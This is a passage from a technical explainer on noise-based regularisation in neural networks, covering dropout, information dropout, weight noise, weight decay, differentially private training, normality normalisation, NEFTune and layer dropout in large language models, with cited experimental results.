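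*Adaptive structured noise injection for shallow and deep neural networks* (Khalfaoui, Boyd and Vert, 2019) derives the penalty for noise that is correlated between activations. If the same random factor multiplies every activation in the layer, the penalty becomes κ² times the variance of the prediction, and spreading the signal across activations no longer reduces it.

### Rare details

Dropout hardly penalises a large weight on an activation that is zero for most examples, because Pⱼ is small for that activation. For classifiers, Wager and colleagues found that each example's contribution to the penalty is also multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. A rare feature can therefore have a large weight with almost no penalty if it makes the prediction confident whenever it appears.

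They tested this with 50 useful features, each active in 4% of examples, and 1,000 useless ones that were always active. With 75 training examples, dropout correctly classified 73% of the test examples that had an active useful feature, compared with 66% for an L2 penalty on the weights. Over all test examples, the figures were 55% and 53%, because most had no active useful feature.

This helps when the rare feature is a telling word in a document, but hurts when it is a scratch that identifies one mislabelled photograph. Suppose that one of a linear decoder's activations responds only to that photograph, out of 50,000, and that the decoder must change its output by 1 to fit it. Fitting the photograph lowers the average squared error by at most 1/50,000, or 0.00002. With σ = 1 and λ = 0.01, it also adds at least about 0.0009 to the loss, because the noise in this activation disturbs the predictions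 for all the other photographs. Training therefore leaves the photograph unfitted. Dropout adds noise only when the activation is on, so the decoder fits half of the change at a dropout rate of 0.5 and still fits a tenth at a rate of 0.9.

So in this model, additive noise protects better against a detector for a single example. The result doesn't carry over to a deep encoder, which can look up the stored label and signal it through the same activations it uses for real horses. It also doesn't settle which method works better in practice. In experiments by Arpit and colleagues, dropout reduced memorising more than mild Gaussian noise did.

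### Information dropout

Ordinary dropout has one rate for all inputs. Achille and Soatto (2016), in *Information Dropout*, let the network choose the noise for each activation and each input, and added a penalty for choosing too little. Their noise is multiplicative and log-normal:

h′ = h·exp(αε), or equivalently ln h′ = ln h + αε

On a logarithmic scale this is ordinary additive Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation α that the network computes from the input.

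The penalty is the KL divergence from a reference distribution, as in VIB. For networks with ReLUs, Achille and Soatto chose a reference that is uniform on the logarithmic scale, because multiplying all weights, biases and activations of such a network by a constant does not change its answer. The penalty on a nonzero activation is then

−ln α + constant

Halving the noise raises the penalty by 0.69 nats, or 1 bit, whatever the size of h. The constant in the formula is arbitrary because no proper probability distribution is uniform over an infinite range, so the formula can be used to compare two noise levels but not to calculate how many bits pass through.

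Under multiplicative noise, the number of bits an activation can carry is finite only if its range is limited. If activations stay between 0.001 and 1,000, noise with α = 0.7 allows roughly 2.3 bits per activation. Widening the range from a factor of a million to a factor of a trillion adds 1 bit. The limit therefore depends on the ratio of the largest activation to the smallest, which an L2 penalty does not control.

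Achille and Soatto showed that their network learned where to add noise. They trained it on large images that each contained one handwritten digit and 21 distracting fragments. With a weak penalty, information about both the digit and the fragments passed through the early layers. With a stronger penalty, so little information about the rest of the image passed through that a map of the penalty was enough to locate the digit.

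In a second test, a network was trained to classify CIFAR-10 photographs partly covered by handwritten digits. A separate network then predicted the digit from the first network's representation. As the penalty rose, the digit predictions became less accurate and the photograph classifications became more accurate. This is direct evidence that noise with an information penalty can remove information about a nuisance, here the digit, which the norm penalty is also meant to do.

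Networks trained with information dropout made fewer errors classifying digits than networks trained with ordinary dropout, especially when the networks were small. Information dropout, which learns how much noise to add, also did better than log-normal noise of constant size with the same variance. In image autoencoders, however, Heek and colleagues found that fixed noise did better than learned noise.

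### Noise on the weights

Noise on the activations limits the information a representation carries about each input, while noise on the weights limits the information the network stores about its training set. In *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, Hinton and van Camp explain weight noise with a sender and a receiver. Both have the training inputs, but only the sender has the correct outputs. The sender trains a network, then transmits its weights and the corrections to its predictions. A network that memorises the training set needs few corrections, but its weights take more bits to transmit.

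A precise weight takes many bits to transmit. If the prediction hardly changes when a weight moves a little, the sender can replace it with a random draw from a Gaussian around it. The receiver can later work out which random bits produced the draw, so those bits carry a message of their own and the sender can subtract them from the bill. For a weight with mean w and noise σ_w, and a reference distribution N(0, 1), the net cost is

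½(w² + σ_w² − 1 − ln σ_w²) nats

This is the VIB penalty with a weight in place of an activation. VIB applies the penalty to the representation of every photograph, whereas the sender transmits the weights only once for the whole training set. A million weights at 0.1 nats each take 100,000 nats, or 2 nats for each of 50,000 photographs. That is slightly less than the 2.3 nats needed to store one random label from ten classes.

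Averaged over training sets, this penalty is an upper bound on I(w; D), so it limits the look-up encoder, which activation noise near the output does not. The penalty does little to stop a simple encoder from copying every photograph.

Noise on the weights makes the activations noisy too. Kingma, Salimans and Welling (2015) used this to speed up training in *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick*. If each weight into a neuron has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ_w, and the layer's input is the vector v, the neuron's total input has Gaussian noise with variance σ_w²‖v‖². For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, drawing this noise directly, rather than separately for each weight, takes a thousand random numbers per example instead of a million. The noise grows with v, as in dropout, so enlarging the activations does not overcome it.

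Multiplying an activation by 1 + κε has the same effect as multiplying its outgoing weights by the same factor. Kingma and colleagues therefore interpreted Gaussian dropout as weight noise proportional to each weight, and showed that the matching penalty limits the number of significant digits in each weight. In variational dropout, the network learns κ. The same multiplicative noise can therefore limit the information in either the weights or the representation, depending on which penalty is used with it.

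### Weight decay

Weight decay adds the sum of the squared weights to the loss. It adds no noise, so by itself it limits neither I(x; h) nor I(w; D). A weight of 0.001 can have as many significant digits as a weight of 1, and in a ReLU network, shrinking one layer's weights and biases and enlarging the next layer's weights by the same factor leaves every prediction unchanged. Small weights also don't reduce the information in a noise-free h; Amjad and Geiger's theorem implies this for smooth activation functions.

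Hinton and van Camp show that if all weights have the same fixed precision, only the term w²/2 in the expression above can change, and that term is weight decay. They call this a crude version of their method and "a terrible waste of bits", because it uses as many bits for a weight that hardly needs to be precise as for one that does.

Weight decay can replace the norm penalty if the activations already have noise. For a linear encoder whose inputs are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1, the mean of ‖h‖² equals the sum of the encoder's squared weights, so the two penalties are the same. In a deep encoder they differ. Doubling the weights of four ReLU layers without biases multiplies the squared weights by 4 but ‖h‖² by 256, and a normalisation layer can keep h large however small the weights become. In experiments by Kirsch and colleagues, the norm penalty increased robustness to the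 attacks they tried, while weight decay reduced it.

Changing the noise can also produce other weight penalties. Li and Liu gave the noise on each connection a variance of σ²/|w|. The connection multiplies the noise by w, so the noise adds a variance of w²·σ²/|w| = σ²|w| to a linear output. Training then penalises the weights' absolute values instead of their squares, which tends to set weak weights to zero.

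### Clipped gradients with noise

Differentially private training also combines a limit on a norm with Gaussian noise, and here the combination yields a proved limit on what the network can learn from any one example. Martín Abadi and colleagues brought it to deep networks in 2016. Each training step works as follows:

1. The program computes the gradient for each example separately.
2. If a gradient is longer than a fixed length C, the program scales it down to C.
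3. It adds the gradients up and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation zC to every element of the sum.
4. It updates the weights with the result.

Removing one photograph from the training set moves the sum by at most C. The KL divergence between the noisy sums with and without it is therefore at most C²/(2z²C²), or 1/(2z²) nats. This is the norm bound ‖h‖²/(2σ²) applied to a gradient instead of a representation. Over T steps the total is at most T/(2z²). With z = 20 and 1,000 steps, the final weights contain at most 1.25 nats of information about any one photograph, even for someone who has all the others, which is less than the 2.3 nats needed to store a random label from ten classes.

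The guarantee is stronger than the one for activation noise because clipping caps each example's contribution, whereas the norm penalty only discourages a large average norm. The noise also can't be turned off after training, because it is already in the weights.

The guarantee usually has two parameters, ε and δ (this ε is a number, not the noise). Adding or removing one example can multiply the probability of any outcome of training by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. This factor is 2.7 at ε = 1 and about 3,000 at ε = 8, so the strength of the guarantee varies greatly across published values of ε.

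Private training lowers accuracy. In 2022 Soham De and colleagues at DeepMind reached 81.4% on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8 and no other data, a record at the time, while networks of the same type trained without privacy exceed 95%. Starting from a network pretrained on other images without privacy, they reached 83.8% on ImageNet with ε = 0.5. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters trained privately from the start with ε of at most 2. Google said it performed about as well as non-private models from about five years earlier.

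### Noise scaled to the activations

*On the Importance of Gaussianizing Representations* proposes normality normalisation, which lies between additive noise and dropout. The method normalises each channel (the activations that one filter produces) and applies a function that makes the channel's distribution closer to Gaussian. It then adds Gaussian noise, during training only, in proportion to the channel's average deviation from its mean.

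This method needs no norm penalty because enlarging a whole channel also enlarges its noise. Unlike dropout, it adds as much noise to a channel's small activations as to its large ones, so it truly limits how much information they can carry. If the activations are Gaussian, the limit is about 0.7 bits per activation at the noise setting of 1.0 used in the vision transformers, and about 1.7 bits at the setting of 0.4 used in the residual networks.

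| Network and dataset | Ordinary normalisation | Normality normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 71.54% | 75.25% |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | 66.40% | 70.12% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 88.89% | 90.41% |

Separate tests showed that the Gaussian-making function and the noise both contribute to these gains in accuracy. In a residual network on another image dataset, the scaled noise also did better than Gaussian dropout and better than noise of the same size in every channel. The paper suggests that dropout does worse because its random factors also multiply the gradients. The comparison is useful evidence for additive noise, but it covers only one network and one dataset, and training takes longer.

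NEFTune, which Neel Jain and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds noise to a language model's word embeddings during training to follow instructions. The noise is uniform rather than Gaussian, and each element becomes smaller as the text gets longer. The method has no norm penalty. NEFTune raised the score of a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters from 29.8% to 64.7% on AlpacaEval, where another language model judges the answers. The model also wrote longer answers, which such judges tend to prefer, and its scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed. Developers at Hugging Face, who added NEFTune to their fine-tuning software, later measured a gain of about 25% on another judged test, MT-Bench, and warned that the gain depends on the dataset and is smaller on some synthetic ones. These tests show a clearer effect on how the model answers than on its knowledge,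 and they don't show that the noise limits information.

### Dropout in large models today

Developers of large language models have mostly stopped using dropout in pretraining. BERT, GPT-2 and T5 used a dropout rate of 0.1, according to *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025), while the report on LLaMA does not mention dropout. Elhoushi and colleagues write that GPT-3 still used it and that PaLM used it only in fine-tuning.

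Language models usually see each text only once during training. The training loss on a new text is therefore close to a test loss, so there is little overfitting for dropout to prevent. Liu and colleagues tested this by training BERT and two Pythia models, with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, at dropout rates of 0, 0.1 and 0.3. The models without dropout did better at text prediction, grammar and question answering. Using dropout for only the first 35% of training was also worse than using none.

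Elhoushi and colleagues note from earlier work that dropout still helps when data are scarce and the model trains on them several times. Liu and colleagues turned it on for fine-tuning, which took more than one pass. Weight decay is still used in pretraining, but Elhoushi and colleagues cite evidence that at this scale it mainly affects optimisation rather than generalisation.

Elhoushi and colleagues argue for bringing back a different kind of dropout, which skips whole transformer layers at random. Over more than 2,400 training runs, with models of up to 8.2 billion parameters, they found that it could save up to 25% of the training computation with a similar or lower validation loss. It worked best when later layers were skipped more often than early ones and the dropout rate fell during training. The trained models also tolerated having layers removed, which made them up to 1.5 times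 as fast in use. The case for layer dropout is that it saves computation, which adding Gaussian noise to the activations does not.
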